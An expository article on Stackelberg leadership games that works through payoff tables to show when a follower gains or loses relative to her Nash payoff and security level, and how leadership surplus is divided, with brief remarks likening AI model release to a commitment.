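# Who gains when one player leads: follower welfare and the division of surplus in mixed-motive games

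## What does it mean to lead, and how do we measure what the follower gains or loses?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a union and an employer both want to avoid a strike but disagree about the wage. Sometimes one player, called the leader, can make a binding choice before the other moves. The other player, called the follower, sees that choice and responds. Leading is usually an advantage, but the follower can end up better off, worse off or exactly as well off as she would have been without a leader, depending on the game.

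The subject began with models of firms. In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot described two producers who each choose how much to sell without seeing the other's choice. Bernhard von Stengel's *Leadership Games* calls this the oldest formally defined game. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, let one firm fix its quantity first, and economists still call the leader's problem a Stackelberg game. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, chose the name "mixed-motive game" for the wide range of games between pure conflict and pure common interest. His test plots each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. The game is mixed if at least one pair of points slopes upward (both players prefer the same outcome) and at least one pair slopes downward (they disagree).

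### One table, played two ways

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small table that illustrates most of the basic ideas. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The game passes Schelling's test. Both players prefer Up-Left to Down-Left, but moving from Up-Left to Up-Right helps the row player and hurts the column player.

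Suppose first that the players choose simultaneously. A best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other does. Up is the row player's best reply to both Left (1 beats 0) and Right (3 beats 2). The column player's best reply is Left to Up and Right to Down. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other. The only one here is Up-Left, so each player's Nash payoff is 1. Down-Right would give the row player 2 without lowering the column player's payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because the row player would switch to Up and get 3.

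Players can also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. If the row player chooses Down with probability *p*, the column player expects a payoff of 1 − *p* from Left and *p* from Right, so Right is her best reply whenever *p* is above one half.

The leadership version of this game keeps the payoffs in the table and changes only the timing. The row player commits first, and the column player sees the commitment before choosing. If the leader commits to Up, the follower plays Left and both get 1. If he commits to Down, she plays Right, and he gets 2 and she gets 1. So he commits to Down, an action he would never take in the simultaneous game.

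This works only if the leader cannot take the choice back and the follower sees it. Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down achieves nothing, because the follower knows the leader would gain 1 by switching to Up afterwards, so she plays Left anyway. In practice too, commitments that are easy to undo win few concessions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's economics prize, gives an example of one that is hard to undo, in which a general burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows he will not retreat.

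A leader may be able to commit to a mixed strategy, in which case the follower knows the probabilities but not which action will be drawn. Airport police who randomize their patrols are in this position if an attacker can watch the schedule for weeks but cannot tell where the guards will be on a given morning. In Conitzer's table, if the leader plays Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, Right is still the follower's better reply, and the leader earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities approach fifty-fifty, his payoff approaches 2.5 and hers falls to 0.5. He would not get this payoff if he showed her the drawn action before she replied, because she would then respond to the action itself.

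A leader may also commit to a rule that makes his action a function of the follower's. The Academy's example is a country that commits to mobilizing its army if and only if its rival mobilizes.

The same order of moves occurs when a developer fixes an AI system's policy before release and a person then learns the system's habits and adapts to them. If the policy was trained to benefit from that adaptation, we cannot tell from the system's score whether the person is better off.

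### Why the follower has to answer every commitment well

In a leadership game, the follower's strategy is a plan that assigns a reply to each commitment the leader could make, including the ones he never makes. The usual solution concept, subgame perfection, requires every reply to be a best reply to the commitment it answers.

For example, in the version where the leader commits to an action, the follower might plan to play Left whatever happens. The leader's best reply to this plan is Up, and the follower's best reply to Up is Left. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. But it rests on the follower's threat to answer Down with Left, and if the leader did commit to Down, carrying out the threat would give the follower 0 instead of 1. Reinhard Selten's 1965 concept of subgame perfection removes equilibria that rest on such threats.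 The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling's analysis of credible commitments with inspiring the concept, and the economist Eric Maskin has noted that von Stackelberg anticipated it by decades in his model.

This assumption greatly weakens the follower's position. Suppose the leader plays Down with probability 0.51. If the follower refuses to go along and plays Left, she gets 0.49 instead of 0.51, while the leader's payoff drops from 2.49 to 0.49. She can therefore reduce his payoff by 2 by giving up only 0.02 of her own. A follower who could commit to refusing would be in a much stronger position, but the leadership game lets only the leader commit.

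At exactly fifty-fifty, the follower loses nothing by refusing, because Left and Right both give her 0.5. Ties are usually assumed to break in the leader's favor, which is a reasonable convention because he can normally get the reply he wants by shifting the odds slightly (hence the figure of 2.49). But the commitment itself can be fragile. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that for almost all payoff tables, the leader's optimal commitment is unique and is either a single action at which no tie can hurt him or a mixture at which the follower has another, equally good reply that makes him strictly worse off. So whenever the best commitment requires randomization, the leader depends on a follower who cares about tiny differences in her own payoff and not at all about his.

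### Three yardsticks for the follower

"Does the follower gain?" needs a point of comparison, and there are three natural ones.

The most common baseline for the follower's gain or loss is her Nash payoff, what she would get if nobody led. Another is what she would get by leading the same game herself, which is relevant to whether she would want to compete for the leader's position. The weakest baseline is her security level, the highest expected payoff she can guarantee whatever the other player does. In Conitzer's table, the column player's security level is 0.5, which she guarantees by tossing a fair coin between Left and Right.

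A follower who plays best replies never gets less than her security level. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, point out that whatever the leader commits to, the follower can still play the strategy that guarantees her security level, and her best reply must do at least as well. By the same reasoning, every Nash payoff is at or above the security level. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in two-player games where players can commit to mixed strategies, leading is at least as good as the Nash payoff. The Nash payoff therefore lies between the security level and the payoff from leading in that setting. This order can fail if players may commit only to single actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who commits to rock loses to paper.

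A follower can clear one rung and miss the next. The following invented game allows commitment to single actions only.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **C** | 5, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is C-c, which gives each player a payoff of 1. (The row player does better with C than A against every column, and the column player does better with c than b against every row. Once A and b are eliminated, the row player also does better with C than B, and the best reply to C is c.) If the row player leads, he commits to A, the column player answers with a, and he gets 4 while she gets 2. If the column player leads, she commits to b, the row player answers with B, and she gets 4. Following therefore gives her twice her Nash payoff but half of what she would get by leading.

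Her gain also depends on whether the leader can commit to mixed strategies. If he could, he would play A and C with equal odds. Replies a and c would then give her the same payoff, he would get 4.5, and her payoff would fall back to 1.

Leonardos and Melolidakis describe a two-by-two game in which optimal commitment gives the leader 2.5 and the follower 0.5, as in Conitzer's table. But the Nash payoffs in their game are 0 and 0, so the follower gains 0.5 from being led, whereas in Conitzer's table she loses half her Nash payoff.

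| Game and type of commitment | Follower gets | Security level | Nash payoff | Payoff from leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, single action | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Conitzer, mixed strategy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Leonardos and Melolidakis, mixed strategy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented game, single action | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

These comparisons are different from a second-mover advantage, which means that the follower earns more than the leader. A follower can earn much less than the leader and still earn far more than her Nash payoff, as in the invented game. The two are related in some settings, however. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, showed that under certain conditions a follower in a symmetric duopoly earns either more than the leader or less than her Nash payoff.

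Many games have several Nash equilibria, which makes "the" Nash payoff ambiguous. The Academy's paper describes two countries that dispute a territory, each of which can mobilize or refrain. In a version with invented numbers, war gives each country 0, mutual restraint gives each 3, and one-sided mobilization gives the aggressor 4 and the other country 1. This game has three equilibria: two in which exactly one country mobilizes, and a third in which each mobilizes with probability one half and expects 2. If one country can commit to mobilizing, the other refrains and gets 1. Compared with the equilibrium that would have occurred without a leader, the follower may have broken even, lost 1 or lost 3. Leonardos and Melolidakis adopt a strict standard and count the follower as worse off only if she gets less than her payoff in every Nash equilibrium. In practice, it is better to compare her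 payoff with the one from the equilibrium that people would actually have played, when there is evidence about that.

### The surplus and the follower's share

The yardsticks tell us whether the follower gains, but not how the players divide what leadership creates. For that, define the surplus from leadership as the sum of both players' payoffs under leadership minus the sum of their Nash payoffs. The follower's share is her gain over the Nash payoff divided by this surplus:

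follower's share = (follower's payoff under leadership − her Nash payoff) ÷ surplus from leadership.

In the invented three-by-three game, the sum of payoffs rises from 2 to 6, a surplus of 4. The follower gains 1, so her share is one quarter. In the game from Leonardos and Melolidakis, the surplus is 3 and her share is one sixth. In Conitzer's table, when the leader commits to Down, the surplus is 1 and her share is zero.

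The follower's share of the surplus is meaningful only if the surplus is positive and neither player loses. Suppose the leader in Conitzer's table commits to the fifty-fifty mixture. The surplus is still 1, but the leader gains 1.5 and the follower loses 0.5. The formula gives the follower a share of minus one half, when in fact the leader took the whole surplus and another 0.5 from the follower. Reporting the gain and the loss separately is clearer in such cases.

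The follower's share of the surplus can exceed 100 percent when leading lowers the sum of the payoffs. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who can also promise payments to the follower. In its opening example, the Nash payoffs are 0 for the leader and 2 for the follower. The leader then commits to a mixed strategy and a payment of 1 if a particular outcome occurs, which gives the leader 1/3 and the follower 2/3. The sum falls from 2 to 1, and the follower loses 4/3 even though she is the one being paid. Dividing her change in payoff, −4/3, by the surplus, −1, gives a share of 133 percent. If the surplus is zero, the share is undefined.

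Adding two people's payoffs has a more basic problem. A player's payoff numbers represent only her own preferences, and multiplying them all by ten does not change how she plays. But if we do this to the follower in the three-by-three game, her gain becomes 10 against the leader's 3, and her share rises from 25 to 77 percent even though neither player behaves differently. She stays above or below each of the three yardsticks as before, because each compares her payoff only with her own payoff in other circumstances. The surplus, the share and the second-mover advantage all require the two players' payoffs to be in a common unit.

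Money is the usual measure of what the follower gains or loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that each unit the leader pays out is worth one unit to the follower, and that both care only about expected amounts. Schelling's example of a drainage ditch fits these assumptions well. The ditch costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two homeowners, so building it creates $600 for the pair, which they can split however they like by adjusting who pays. He contrasts it with a scout troop that needs one leader for ten hours a week and is worth eight hours of time to each of two neighbors. The combined benefit again exceeds the time required, but one person has to do the whole job, and Schelling thought it far from certain that the neighbors would find a way to compensate him. Even when money changes hands, each player's share is measured in dollars, not well-being, and a quarter of the surplus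 may matter more to a poor follower than the other three quarters do to a rich leader.

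## Why does the right to commit not hurt the leader, and what does the follower get in return?

Commitment does not hurt the leader if he can commit to his Nash equilibrium strategy and count on the follower to reply with hers. Both then get their Nash payoffs, and the leader may do better still by committing to a different strategy. But in a mixed equilibrium the follower has several equally good replies, and once the leader has committed, she could pick the one that is worst for him without lowering her own payoff.

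*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that in finite two-player games, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval. The top is at least as high as his highest Nash payoff in the simultaneous game, and the bottom is at least as high as his lowest. In generic games, meaning those without exact coincidences among the payoffs, the interval is a single number, so leading is at least as good for him as his best Nash equilibrium, but the theorem guarantees much less for the follower.

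### An inspector who commits

Suppose an inspector checks whether a factory owner obeys a pollution limit. The inspector loses 1 from an inspection, 10 from a violation he misses, and 6 in total from a violation he catches. The owner gains 10 from a violation the inspector misses and loses 90 from one the inspector catches.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |
| **Don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |

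If the inspector and the owner choose simultaneously, no pair of single actions is stable. He wants to stay home if she complies, but if he stays home, she wants to cheat. If she cheats, he wants to inspect, and if he inspects, she wants to comply. In the only Nash equilibrium, he inspects with probability 1/10, so her expected payoff is 0 whether she cheats (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0) or complies. She cheats with probability 1/5, so his expected payoff is −2 whether he inspects or stays home.

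If the inspector commits to inspecting 11 percent of the time, cheating would give the owner an expected payoff of −1, so she complies, and his expected payoff is −0.11. He can lower the probability toward 10 percent, and in the equilibrium of the leadership game he inspects exactly 10 percent of the time and she always complies. The inspector then gets −0.1 on average and the owner gets 0. Leadership creates a surplus of 1.9, all of which goes to the inspector.

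The inspector inspects as often when he leads as he does in the Nash equilibrium, so his gain comes entirely from the owner's reply. At an inspection rate of 10 percent, he gets −0.1 if she complies and −9.6 if she cheats. In the Nash equilibrium she complies with probability 4/5 and cheats with probability 1/5, so he gets −2 on average. When he leads, she always complies and he gets −0.1. She loses nothing by complying, because both replies are worth 0 to her.

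Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that this happens in every two-by-two game where the players' preferences run in such a circle and the leader, at his equilibrium mixture, prefers one of the follower's replies. The leader gains while keeping his Nash probabilities, and the follower's expected payoff stays the same. He also extends the result to inspections over many periods. Suppose there are two periods, one available inspection and an owner who wants to cheat once. If she succeeds, she gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If she is caught, she loses 1 and he loses 1/2. The inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability 1/3. Cheating immediately gives her 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting also gives her 1/3, because she can cheat safely in the second period if the inspection has been used. Without commitment, she cheats in the first period with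 probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. With commitment, she waits and he loses only 1/3 on average, while her expected payoff is still 1/3.

As in Conitzer's table, an announcement alone would not be enough, because an inspector who is sure that the owner will comply would rather save the cost of inspecting. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector use a randomizing device, a "roulette wheel", whose probabilities the owner can verify.

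### Why it works in larger games

The general argument starts by grouping the leader's mixed strategies into best-reply regions. The region for a given reply contains every mixed strategy against which that reply is best for the follower. In the inspection game, the region for cheating runs from 0 to 10 percent and the region for complying from 10 to 100 percent. They share the point at 10 percent, where the owner is indifferent. If the leader has three actions, his mixed strategies form a triangle, and the regions are polygons that cover it and meet along their edges.

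Next, find the leader's best commitment within each region. With the reply fixed, his expected payoff is a straight-line function of his probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the region. Write *x(i)* for the probability of his action *i*, and *a(i, j)* and *b(i, j)* for the leader's and follower's payoffs when he plays *i* and she replies *j*. For each reply *j* he solves

maximize Σ *x(i) a(i, j)*, subject to Σ *x(i) b(i, j)* ≥ Σ *x(i) b(i, k)* for every other reply *k*.

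This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The leader solves one for each of the follower's replies and picks the best result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend this method to leaders who can also promise payments.

In a Nash equilibrium, the leader's strategy lies in the region of every reply that the follower uses. The leader's payoff is an average over those replies, so at least one of them gives him that average or more. Maximizing over the region of that reply therefore gives him at least his Nash payoff.

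The leader's best corner usually lies on the border between regions, where the follower is tied between replies. If the region he wants has an interior, he can move slightly inside it, where the desired reply is her only best one, and lose as little payoff as he likes. Von Stengel and Zamir call such a reply inducible. The leader's ability to make this move also explains why the follower breaks the tie in his favor in equilibrium. If she did not, he would have no best commitment, because an inspector at 10.1 percent would prefer 10.01, and at 10.01 he would prefer 10.001. According to von Stengel, Michael Maschler postulated the favorable reply in his 1966 work on inspections, noting that the inspector could otherwise get arbitrarily close to the same payoff. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir derived it from subgame perfection in 1991.

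Some replies are not inducible, and this is why the theorem speaks of an interval. Leonardos and Melolidakis give this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Down** | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Up-Right, which gives each player 2. If the leader commits to Down, the follower gets 0 whatever she does, and he gets 3 if she chooses Left. But if he plays Up with any positive probability, she strictly prefers Right. Left is a best response only to pure Down, a region with no interior, so he cannot adjust his commitment to make her strictly prefer Left. His equilibrium payoff as leader can be anywhere from 2 to 3, depending on how she breaks the tie. If he can count on her to break it in his favor, he commits to Down, and her payoff falls from 2 to 0.

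### A mediator does not help the leader more than leading does

The theorem also covers correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know, and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but a mediator can sometimes give the players higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium does.

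In the mobilization game from the previous section, war gives each country 0, mutual restraint gives each 3, and one-sided mobilization gives the aggressor 4 and the other country 1. Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among mutual restraint and the two outcomes in which one country mobilizes. A country told to hold back thinks the other is equally likely to mobilize or hold back, so it expects 2 whether it obeys or not. A country told to mobilize knows the other will hold back, so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. Both obey, and each expects 8/3, which is more than the 2 it gets in the mixed Nash equilibrium but less than the 4 it gets by leading and mobilizing.

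The same regions show why the leader does at least as well by committing as he does with a mediator. When the follower hears the recommendation *j*, she forms a belief about what the leader was told to do, which is a probability distribution over his actions. *j* must be a best reply to that belief, or she would disobey, so the belief lies in the region of *j*. The leader's payoff with a mediator is an average of what he gets at such points, while committing lets him choose the best point in any region.

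### Why the leader needs to be able to mix

The 2010 article by von Stengel and Zamir begins with a wider class of games, those with convex strategy sets. A set is convex if any weighted average of two available strategies is also available. Mixed strategies form a convex set, and so do the output choices of a firm that can produce any quantity between zero and its capacity. With a convex set, unlike a list of single actions, the leader can move part of the way from one commitment toward another, as he does when he induces a reply.

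Without this freedom, commitment can hurt. Suppose a guard can watch one of two identical doors, and a burglary costs him 10 and gains the burglar 10. If they choose simultaneously, each picks a door at random, and the guard loses 5 on average. If the guard has to announce a door, the burglar uses the other one and the guard loses 10. Committing to a coin toss brings his average loss back to 5.

It does not bring him below 5, because the guard's and burglar's interests are directly opposed. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that in such games, and in a somewhat larger class where a player who gains by changing strategy never helps the other, the security level, the Nash payoff and the leadership payoff are all equal, so leadership changes nothing for either side. In other games, even committing to a single action can help the leader. The inspector who always inspects gets −1, which is better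 than his Nash payoff of −2 but a loss ten times as large as with his best mixture.

Leonardos and Melolidakis also prove that in generic games, an optimal commitment to a single action is always part of a Nash equilibrium. If the follower has a unique best reply to that action, the leader could shift a little probability to any other action without changing her reply. Because the commitment is optimal, no such shift raises his payoff, so his action is already a best reply to hers. A pure commitment can still help him by selecting the equilibrium he likes best, as mobilizing does, but he has to randomize to get more than his best Nash payoff.

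Leading also protects him from being hurt by having more options. If the row player in Conitzer's table had only the action Down, the column player would reply Right, giving him 2. If he also has Up, his Nash payoff falls to 1, because she now expects him to use it. A leader can ignore an action he does not want, and Leonardos and Melolidakis note that extra actions never lower what he can get by leading.

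### How fragile is a mixed commitment?

Needing to randomize has a drawback for the leader, because his best mixture normally leaves the follower indifferent between replies. If the follower had a unique best reply there, the leader could shift his probabilities slightly in either of two opposite directions without changing that reply. His payoff is linear in the probabilities when the reply is fixed, so one of the shifts would raise it unless it were flat in both directions. How the follower breaks the tie matters to the leader, since two replies would give him the same payoff only by coincidence.

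Bulinski and colleagues prove that the leader's optimal mixture is almost always unstable, meaning that the follower is indifferent between replies and can hurt the leader by how it breaks the tie. The theorem holds even if the follower's payoffs are fixed in advance and only the leader's vary at random. Together with the result of Leonardos and Melolidakis, it implies that in almost all games, an optimal commitment that gives the leader more than every Nash equilibrium is unstable.

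The damage can be large. In the inspection game, the inspector would lose 9.5 if the owner chose her other equally good reply. Bulinski and colleagues define this gap as the leader's loss if the follower picks whichever of her best replies is worst for him. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, the probability that his best commitment is mixed and has a gap of at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/*W*, where the constant depends only on the number of actions. So a mixed optimum with a negligible gap is rare when payoffs vary widely.

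The leader can usually move away from the tie by giving up some payoff for a comfortable margin. In the inspection game this loss is small. Raising the inspection rate to 15 percent lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.15 instead of 0.10, and the owner would then lose 5 by cheating. The loss is larger in Conitzer's table, where the leader has to play Down with probability 0.6 to make the follower prefer Right by 0.2. This lowers his payoff from 2.5 to 2.4 and raises hers from 0.5 to 0.6. She gains because he cannot rely on her to act on tiny differences.

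Sometimes the leader cannot make the small shift in strategy that would induce the desired reply. Bulinski and colleagues point to earlier work on security games in which limits on the possible patrols rule out this shift. In those games, assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor can overstate the defender's payoff.

### Two followers can turn commitment against the leader

With three or more players, the guarantee fails. In one example, a leader and two followers each choose A or B. If all three choose the same letter, the leader loses 5 and each follower gains 5. Otherwise, everyone gets 0.

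In one Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, all three players toss fair coins. Both followers match the leader with probability 1/4, so his expected payoff is −5/4. In the other two equilibria, the leader picks one letter and both followers pick the other. He gets 0, and neither follower can produce a match by switching alone. His worst Nash payoff is therefore −5/4.

Now suppose he commits to a fair coin toss and the followers see this. Both can choose A, and they match him half the time, which gives him −5/2 and each of them 5/2. Any other mixture is worse for him if they both choose the likelier letter. His commitment makes it safe for them to settle on A, because he can no longer switch to B when he expects them to choose A.

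The argument for two players fails with two followers at the step where the leader induces a reply. Each reply in a single follower's mixture is optimal on its own, so the leader can induce the one he likes best. With two followers, his Nash payoff of −5/4 is an average over four combinations of their choices, including two in which they choose different letters and he loses nothing. But he cannot induce either mismatch with a fair coin toss or slightly different odds, since it is not an equilibrium when either follower would gain by switching to the other's letter.

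The followers might instead fail to coordinate and toss coins as before, and the leader would get −5/4 again. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) argues that favorable tie-breaking is reasonable with one follower, who is indifferent among her best replies, but that a leader with several followers cannot be sure which equilibrium they will play. It therefore has the leader plan for the worst equilibrium. In this game, that means committing to the fair coin and expecting −5/2.

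### What the follower is assured of

With a single follower, the leader is guaranteed at least a Nash payoff, while the follower is guaranteed only her security level. No higher guarantee for the follower holds in all games, because the leader's best mixture in Conitzer's table gives the follower exactly that level. The factory owner also gets only her security level of 0, but she loses nothing because her Nash payoff is also 0.

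The two guarantees differ because the linear program's constraints require the chosen reply to be at least as good for the follower as her other replies *to the same commitment*, but don't require her to do as well as she would have without a leader. An employer has to match what a candidate could earn elsewhere, but a leader in these games does not have to persuade the follower to take part.

The leader maximizes his own payoff and isn't trying to push the follower down to her security level. Any effect on her payoff is a side effect. In another table from Leonardos and Melolidakis, the leader's best commitment raises his payoff from 2.5 to 3.5 and leaves the follower with her Nash payoff of 2.5, although her security level is only 2. In other games, the leader makes the follower better off than she would have been without a leader, even though he is still maximizing his own payoff.

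## When does the follower gain or lose in games with a few actions?

The leader's best mixture usually leaves the follower indifferent, so her payoff depends on the value of her next-best reply after he commits. His commitment raises or lowers that value in some games, but in others he cannot change it.

### A provider who commits to quality

In a textbook example, a provider chooses between good and poor service, and a customer decides whether to buy.

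| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Good service** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Poor service** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Poor service gives the provider a higher payoff whether or not the customer buys. The customer expects poor service and doesn't buy, so each gets a Nash payoff of 1. If the provider can commit to good service, the customer buys and both get 2. They split the total surplus over the Nash payoffs, which is 2, equally.

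He may now commit to a mixed strategy, giving good service a fraction *p* of the time. If she buys, she expects 2*p* and he expects 3 − *p*. Not buying gives her 1, so she buys as long as *p* is at least 1/2. He therefore sets *p* at 1/2, which gives him 5/2 and her 1. Compared with a commitment to good service every time, he gains 1/2 and she loses 1. The surplus shrinks from 2 to 3/2, and her share of it falls from 1/2 to zero.

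The customer is better off if the provider can set *p* only coarsely. If he were limited to steps of one third, he would choose 2/3, and she would get 4/3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 comparison of game theory and reinforcement learning, lists frozen weights as a form of credible commitment. A company that releases an AI model with frozen weights and partly random outputs has in effect committed to a mixture, and it may be able to tune it very finely.

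### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. The theory here assumes that she cares only about her own money, although real responders often turn down small offers.

To compare this with simultaneous play, suppose he writes down an offer while she writes down the smallest offer she will accept. Any split can then be a Nash equilibrium. If her minimum is $4, his best reply is to offer $4, and if he offers $4, she can't gain by changing her minimum. There is also an equilibrium in which he offers nothing, she demands the full $10, and both get nothing.

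When the proposer leads, the responder sees his offer before replying. Rejecting $1 would cost her $1, so a threat to reject anything below $4 is not credible. In equilibrium he offers nothing and she accepts, so she gets her security level of zero. (If offers must be in whole cents, there is another equilibrium in which she rejects zero and he offers one cent.) She loses $5 by following if the two would otherwise have split the money equally, and nothing if they would have failed to agree. If she could commit to a minimum before he made his offer, she could take almost everything.

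If she could instead earn $3 elsewhere by rejecting, he would have to offer her $3. Like the customer who can decline to buy, she gets exactly what her alternative is worth, and the leader cannot make that alternative worse.

### When the leader can spoil the alternative

In the next game he can.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

The leader earns more from Bottom than from Top whatever the follower does. In the simultaneous game he plays Bottom and her best response is Right, so the Nash payoffs are 1 for him and 2 for her.

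He would like her to play Left. If he commits to Top with probability 2/3, Left gives her 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 and Right gives her 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. She is indifferent and plays Left, and he gets 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3. He gains 4/3, and she loses 4/3 and falls to her security level, so leadership creates no surplus. Right gave her 2 when he was certain to play Bottom, but it gives her only 2/3 against the mixture, so he can now get her to play Left with a much smaller payoff.

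Leonardos and Melolidakis worked out exactly when this happens in generic two-by-two games. The follower can end up below her payoff in every Nash equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The leader has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that pays him less than his other action whatever the follower does.
2. Some mixture makes the follower indifferent and, with one of her replies, pays the leader at least his Nash payoff.
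3. The follower's security level is below her Nash payoff.

The follower is certain to lose if the mixture gives the leader more than his Nash payoff. If it gives him exactly that payoff, he has another commitment that is equally good for him and does not hurt her.

The dominated action matters because, without one, the leader's best commitment is always a strategy from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower gets her payoff from that equilibrium. This is why the factory owner in the inspection game broke even. When neither of the leader's actions is dominated, a mixture that makes the follower indifferent is part of some Nash equilibrium, since she also has a mixture that makes him indifferent. A dominated action never appears in a Nash equilibrium, so a leader who commits to using one can lead the follower to an outcome that simultaneous play would not produce.

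That can also be good for her. Her Nash reply is still one of her best replies to the leader's mixture, so her payoff equals what that reply would give her. This is a weighted average of her Nash payoff, which she gets when he plays his usual action, and her payoff from the same reply when he plays the dominated one. She therefore gains if her Nash reply gives her more against the dominated action than against the usual one, and loses if it gives her less. In the table above, Right gives her 2 against Bottom and 0 against Top, so she loses. In the quality game, not buying gives her 1 against either kind of service, so she breaks even.

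The leader can make the follower indifferent between her actions only if her best reply to one of his actions differs from her best reply to the other. Ignoring ties, six rankings of her four payoffs fit that pattern. She gains in only one of them, where both of her payoffs against his dominated action are higher than both of her payoffs against his usual action. If he can commit only to single actions, she gains from a commitment to the dominated action whenever her best payoff against it exceeds her Nash payoff, which is true in three of the six rankings.

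### Best replies do not settle who gains

A game from Leonardos and Melolidakis contains such a gift.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 10, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

Bottom is dominated for the leader, and the only Nash equilibrium is Top-Left, where each player gets 3. The follower gets at least 8 if the leader plays Bottom and at most 3 if he plays Top. He wants her to play Right, which she will do if he plays Bottom often enough. His best commitment is to play Bottom with probability 2/3, which gives him 9⅓ and her 6⅓. Her gain of 3⅓ is about 34 percent of the surplus of 9⅔.

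Now subtract 8 from both of the leader's payoffs in the Right column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 8 | 1, 9 |

The subtraction doesn't change the leader's best replies, because it lowers his payoffs from Top and Bottom equally when the follower plays Right. Her payoffs don't change, so both games have the same best replies and the same Nash equilibrium, and simultaneous play would look the same in both. But the mixture that made her play Right would now give the leader only 4/3, so he commits to Top instead, and both players stay at 3.

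The follower misses out on 3⅓ although nothing about her own situation has changed. Against each of her actions, Bottom gives the leader less than he could get otherwise, so he plays it only if her reply raises his payoff enough to make up the loss. Best replies show which action a player prefers against each action of the other player, but not how much the other player's choice affects his payoff.

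### The same play, and any payoff for the follower

The follower's payoff can vary just as freely when the leader's behavior stays the same. Leonardos and Melolidakis cite a three-by-three game with an adjustable number from the 2004 version of von Stengel and Zamir's article, which showed that a follower can get more or less than her Nash payoff. The following invented game is similar. It is symmetric, so each player faces the same choices and payoffs, and *d* can be any number.

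| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 3 − *d*, 3 − *d* | 2, 5 − *d* | 0, 4 − *d* |
| **Medium** | 5 − *d*, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Low** | 4 − *d*, 0 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player loses *d* whenever the other player chooses High. This loss can represent a side effect, such as noise from a neighbor's workshop. The player loses *d* whatever she does herself, so it doesn't affect her best replies.

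High gives a lower payoff than Low against every action, so neither player uses it in the simultaneous game. Once High is eliminated, Medium also gives a lower payoff than Low. Both players therefore choose Low, and each gets a Nash payoff of 2 whatever *d* is.

A leader does better if the follower replies with Medium. She prefers Medium to Low by 1 when he plays High, but Low to Medium by 1 when he plays Medium or Low, so he has to play High at least half the time to get that reply. He plays Low the other half, because Low gives him 3 against her Medium, while Medium gives him 2. His expected payoff is then (2 + 3)/2 = 5/2. He could get no more than 2 if she replied with Low, and she never replies with High, so mixing High and Low equally is his best commitment. It gives her (5 − *d*)/2 + 1/2 = 3 − *d*/2.

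| *d* | Leader | Follower | Follower's security level | Surplus | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | not defined |

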